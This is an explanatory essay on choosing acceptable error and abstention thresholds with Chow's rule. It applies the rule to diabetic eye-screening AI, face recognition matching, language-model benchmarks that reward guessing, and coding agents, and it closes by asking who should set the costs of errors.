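*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a more general form of the rule, in which a system abstains when its best available answer has a higher expected cost than abstaining. This also works when false alarms and misses have different costs. Suppose a miss costs 20, a false alarm 5 and a referral to a doctor 1. The system should clear patients whose risk is below 5%, raise an alarm for those above 80%, and refer everyone in between.

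A higher confidence threshold means fewer errors but also fewer answers. For example, a system might be able to answer 500 of 1,000 questions with 99% confidence, 300 with 90% and 200 with 60%. The costs are again 1 for abstaining and 20 for an error.

| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Errors | Share of answers that are wrong | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% | 2,300 |
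| 80% | 800 | 35 | 4.4% | 900 |
| 95% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 600 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | | 1,000 |

Setting the threshold at 80% avoids 80 errors but requires 200 abstentions, or 2.5 for each error avoided. Raising it from 80% to 95% requires 10 more abstentions for each additional error avoided. Avoiding the last five errors would require 100 abstentions per error, which is too many when an error is only 20 times as bad as an abstention. By this standard, those five errors are acceptable even though the system could avoid them.

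Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system abstains at each confidence threshold. In the example, we can work out that the 200 least certain questions contain about 80 errors without knowing the right answers. This greatly reduces the testing needed, but only if the confidence figures are accurate.

Both rules depend on calibration. If a system is right only 90% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, each answer at the threshold has an expected error cost of 2, twice the cost of abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images.

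If a system is consistently overconfident, developers can correct its confidence figures using cases with known answers. This becomes harder as errors become more serious, because a stricter standard takes more test cases to verify. A system that is well calibrated on average can still be badly overconfident about unfamiliar kinds of cases, where abstaining would matter most.

### An eye test for people with diabetes

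Developers of medical tests usually set targets for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. They don't usually publish a cost for each mistake, but choosing these targets means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case.

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised an AI system to make a diagnosis on its own for the first time. The system, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the system decides whether the disease is more than mild, without needing a clinician to read the images. Patients with more than mild disease should see an eye specialist.

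*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The clinic staff who operated the cameras had four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider pictures of the same eyes, and three trained readers at a specialist centre decided by majority who had the disease. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside company kept the software locked until the trial ended.

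| | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The researchers had discussed the targets with the FDA in advance, but the trial's formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. The interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target, so the trial did not prove that the system meets it in general.

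The system missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, mostly the less dangerous cases. It detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, including all 16 with the most advanced form. A patient it wrongly clears should have another test a year later, although the system may repeat the mistake. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination but not to needless treatment, because the specialist will see that the eye is healthy. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore treat sensitivity as the measure of patient safety.

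Given these figures, the test is worth using only if the harm of a miss falls within a certain range. Suppose 120 of 1,000 patients have the disease, about the share in one trial of a later system. IDx-DR would miss about 15 of them and refer about 82 healthy people. If a miss were more than about 52 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it would be better to skip the test and send everyone to a specialist. If it were less than about 0.8 times as bad, it would be better to refer nobody. Blindness is surely worse than 52 unnecessary eye examinations, but most misses don't lead to blindness, so the average miss could well fall within this range.

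Sending everyone with diabetes to a specialist would also leave cases undetected, because fewer than half have the eye examinations they are supposed to have. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected between 33% and 73% of cases, judged by the same reference standard. A test that misses 13% of cases can therefore improve on both referral to specialists and the specialists' own examinations.

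The system also abstained for 33 of 852 people, whose pictures it rated too poor to use even after repeated attempts and eye drops to widen the pupils. Ten of those 33 had more than mild disease. If the clinic sends all 33 to a specialist, the only harm is the cost of the visits, but if it sends them home, ten more people with the disease go undetected.

A newer system, AEYE-DS, needs only one picture of each eye. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials with goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. Sensitivity was 92% or 93% in each trial, and specificity ranged from 89% to 94%. In the largest trial, the percentages imply that the system detected 53 of 57 people with the disease and wrongly referred 35 people without it, so about 40% of its referrals were unnecessary.

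With only 57 cases, the interval for AEYE-DS's sensitivity runs from 83% to 97% and overlaps with that of IDx-DR. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer, and no study has compared the two systems on the same patients. The trials therefore don't establish that AEYE-DS is better, though it may well be. IDx aimed for higher sensitivity than specificity, and AEYE Health aimed for the reverse. The FDA cleared both systems, which suggests that it doesn't hold all makers to one fixed ratio of costs.

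Whether a test's error rate is acceptable also depends on how many patients the test reaches. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how IDx's successor company later paired its system with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye and covers less of the retina. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, whose company is a competitor, give the paired system's sensitivity as 81% and its specificity as 82%. The lower accuracy could still be worthwhile if the cheaper camera allows more patients to be tested. A test with 81% sensitivity that reaches 60% of patients finds 49% of the disease, while one with 87% sensitivity that reaches half of them finds 44%. So far neither kind of test has reached many people. According to Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, the first two autonomous systems account for less than 0.1% of US screenings.

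### Unlocking a phone and searching a database

Face recognition software gives each pair of pictures a similarity score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches between different people but more misses, in which the software fails to recognise the right person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) reports how both error rates change with the threshold. Operators usually choose a false match rate first and accept the miss rate that results.

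ROC (2025), an American face recognition company, says that NIST compares products' miss rates at a false match rate of one in a million for one-to-one comparisons, such as checking that a traveller matches a passport. Apple says a random stranger has less than a one in a million chance of unlocking someone's iPhone using Face ID. After a miss, the owner spends a few seconds typing a passcode, whereas a false match could give a thief access to the owner's messages and bank account.

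An invented example shows how bad an intrusion must be to justify such a strict rate. Suppose that tightening the false match rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million raises the rate at which the phone fails to recognize its owner from 0.5% to 1%, and that strangers make 10,000 of every million attempts to unlock a phone. Per million attempts, the stricter setting keeps out about one more stranger and makes owners type their passcodes about 5,000 more times. It is the better choice if one intrusion is worse than typing a passcode 5,000 times, and most people would probably say the intrusion is worse. The false match rate applies only to random strangers, though, and an owner's identical twin is much more likely to unlock the phone.

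Searching a database needs a far stricter threshold because each search makes so many comparisons. If each comparison has a false match rate f, and errors are independent, the chance that a search through N people returns at least one stranger is

1 − (1 − f)^N

The largest current NIST search test covers 12 million identities, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company that sells face recognition systems. At a false match rate of one in a million, which suits a phone, a search of that size would return about 12 strangers. To return a stranger in only one search in 1,000, the software would need a false match rate of about one in 12 billion. Errors are not independent, since relatives look alike and some faces resemble many others, but the calculation shows why a false match rate low enough for phones may be too high for searching a large database.

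NIST therefore tests searches by fixing the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return somebody, and counting the misses at that rate. A rate of 0.001 means one false result in about 1,000 such searches, as the biometrics company Neurotechnology explains. IDEMIA says its errors in identifying people from visa photographs have fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. An operator could use such an improvement to reduce false results, misses or both.

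Fingerprint software can keep both missed matches and false matches rare. In a NIST search of 1.6 million images of index fingers, IDEMIA's software missed 0.03% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*. Fingerprints are taken under more controlled conditions than most photographs, so this result doesn't indicate how well face recognition would work on a blurred picture from a security camera.

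Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through an airport in a day, and ten are on a watch list. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the system flags about 100 innocent people and at most ten wanted ones, so at most about 9% of its alerts are right. That may justify a second look at a passport, but it would not justify an arrest. If arresting the wrong person is nine times as bad as letting the right one go, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 90% for the probability that the match is right.

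How people use the result therefore matters as much as the error rate. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) distinguishes identification, in which the software returns only matches above a threshold, from investigation, in which the threshold is zero, so the software always returns its closest candidates and a person decides whether any of them match. An investigative search almost never misses the wanted person because of a low score, but if that person isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. This works if investigators look for independent evidence. If they don't, they may arrest the wrong person. In 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed after a search matched his licence photograph to a shop's security video.

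### Stating the penalty in the question

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a model maximizes its expected score by guessing whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use these scores to decide which models to release and which training methods to keep, so throughout development they favor models that guess.

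Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini (cautious) | o4-mini (guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

By the usual measure, the guessing model is slightly better. Deducting even 0.05 points for each wrong answer would erase that lead. With a deduction of one point, the cautious model would score −4 per 100 questions and the guessing model −51. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0, so even the cautious model guessed too often for a user who considers an error as bad as a right answer is good.

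Kalai and colleagues' remedy in their *Nature* paper is to state the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with confidence p expects p − L·(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

This is Chow's rule in a different form. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + L, so losses of 1 and 20 correspond to a penalty of L = 19 and a confidence threshold of 95%. Test designers have penalised wrong answers for decades; the difference here is that a model given the penalty can adjust to it.

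They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models released in 2025. They compared answering directly with a safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the average score per question.

| Model | Usual scoring, direct answer | Usual scoring, safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, direct answer | Stated penalty of 1, safeguard |
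|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced every model's errors. It lowered every score under the usual scoring but raised every score when the question stated a penalty. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that makes the model more reliable.

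Stating the penalty also helped by itself. With direct answers and a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. These models could partly tell which answers were doubtful, but did not use that information until the question mentioned the penalty.

That sense was not accurate enough for higher penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, which call for at least 75% and 90% confidence, all four models had negative scores when they answered directly, so they would have scored better by always abstaining. Telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't help much if its confidence far exceeds its accuracy.

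Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard improved scores when they told the model there was no penalty. But there they used a different procedure, which picked the better of two answers and never abstained. The result shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, but it doesn't test whether abstaining can. The safeguard also uses about three times as many calls to the model, which the scores don't take into account.

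A rerun of the comparison between the cautious model, GPT-5-mini, and the guessing model, o4-mini, gives clearer support for open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question. Under the usual scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and o4-mini 20.6%. When the question said that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had therefore scored lower under the usual scoring because it held back answers. Stating the scoring allows a model to be cautious without appearing less capable.

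Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, outside a test, users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. Someone asking for the load limit of a lift needs a much more certain answer than someone asking what an acronym might stand for. The model has to estimate the stakes from the question, and a test with stated penalties can't measure how well it does this.

### When a high error rate is tolerable

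A system that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers gain from coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

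Whether these rates are good enough depends on how long it takes to tell success from failure. If an agent succeeds with probability p at a task that would take a person h hours, delegating the task saves p·h hours on average, before subtracting the time spent writing the request and checking the result. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, that is about 83 minutes, so a researcher who can write the request and check the result in 20 minutes saves about an hour on average. For a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, it is 126 minutes, which leaves more time for checking even though the agent fails more often.

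Undetected failures can eliminate this gain. Suppose the researcher overlooks 5% of failures, and each one later takes 20 hours to find and repair. Repairs then take an average of about 32 minutes per delegated task, so delegation saves time only if checking takes less than 50 minutes. If each repair took 60 hours, delegation would lose time even if checking took none. Computing also costs money. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for a single researcher.

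Chow's rule also covers checking if we replace the cost of abstaining with the cost of a check. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, using it unchecked makes sense only when the expected cost of an error, (1 − p)·c_error, is less than the cost of a check, c_check. With a 54% failure rate, an error would have to cost less than about twice as much as a check, so researchers should check nearly everything that matters. The number of harmful errors then depends on how well they check, and the agent's success rate determines how much time it saves them.

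### Comparing the cases

Severity, reversibility, the cost of checking and who bears the harm explain most of the differences between these applications.

| Error | Likely harm | Can it be undone? | Cost of checking | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye test misses disease | Delayed treatment, sometimes loss of sight | Often, if the next test finds it in time | A specialist's examination | Patient |
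| Phone rejects its owner | A few seconds' delay | Yes | Typing a passcode | Owner |
| Phone admits a stranger | Theft or loss of privacy | Partly | Nobody is there to check | Owner |
| Police search returns the wrong person | Wrongful arrest | Only partly | Hours of investigation | Someone who may not know of the search |
| Chatbot gives a false fact | Ranges from trivial to fatal | Depends on its use | Seconds to hours | User, or anyone who relies on the answer |
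| Research agent fails at a task | Lost time or faulty code | Usually | Minutes to hours | Mostly the company using it |

A higher error rate can be acceptable, even when the possible harm is severe, if mistakes are likely to be caught in time. The eye test can acceptably miss one case in eight because the disease usually progresses slowly enough for another test to catch it. Losing one's sight is worse than losing one's privacy, but a phone needs a much stricter limit on false matches because a later check can't keep out a thief who is already reading the owner's messages.

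Making a system's output easy to check helps only if the user has a reason to check it. A researcher whose experiment will fail if an AI agent's code is wrong is likely to read the code. A police officer who accepts a false face recognition match may suffer much less than the person arrested. Language models are the hardest case because one system answers both trivial and dangerous questions, so no single error rate can be right for all of them.

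### Who chooses the costs

The main objection to this standard is that whoever sets the costs may not bear the harm. Suppose an error costs 20 and an abstention 1, so the system should answer only when it is at least 95% confident. If the company that runs the system bears only a tenth of the harm, an error costs it 2, and its threshold falls to 50%. If it bears less than a twentieth, its best policy is to answer everything. The company could therefore apply Chow's rule perfectly and still harm its customers. The usual benchmarks are an extreme example, since the people who choose the scoring bear none of the harm when a user believes a wrong answer.

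One reply is to make whoever sets the threshold pay for the errors. The maker of IDx-DR partly does this by accepting contractual liability in place of the clinicians who use it, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". A manufacturer that has to compensate patients for missed disease has a reason to consider their losses when choosing a threshold. But liability works only if the victims find out about the error, can prove what caused it and receive compensation that matches the harm. A patient may never learn that a test two years earlier should have detected the disease.

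Another option is to let someone other than the developer choose the acceptable error. The FDA discussed the eye test's targets with the manufacturer before the trial, so the company couldn't set them afterwards to match its results. Users of a language model can decide directly how much a mistake counts by stating a penalty for it in their question. That is reasonable when only the user would suffer from a mistake, but not when the user is a landlord checking a tenant or a doctor treating a patient.

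These replies answer the objection when the people at risk are protected by a regulator or a contract, or can choose whether to take the risk. They are much weaker for police searches, because a person harmed by a false match usually has none of these protections. Publishing the threshold and the number of false matches would at least let outsiders see what costs the police had assumed. Even then, a low total cost could hide severe harm to a few people, so there is a good case for combining the cost calculation with a fixed limit on the worst outcomes. For example, police could choose the search threshold that finds the most suspects for the effort, subject to a rule that nobody may be arrested on a face match alone.
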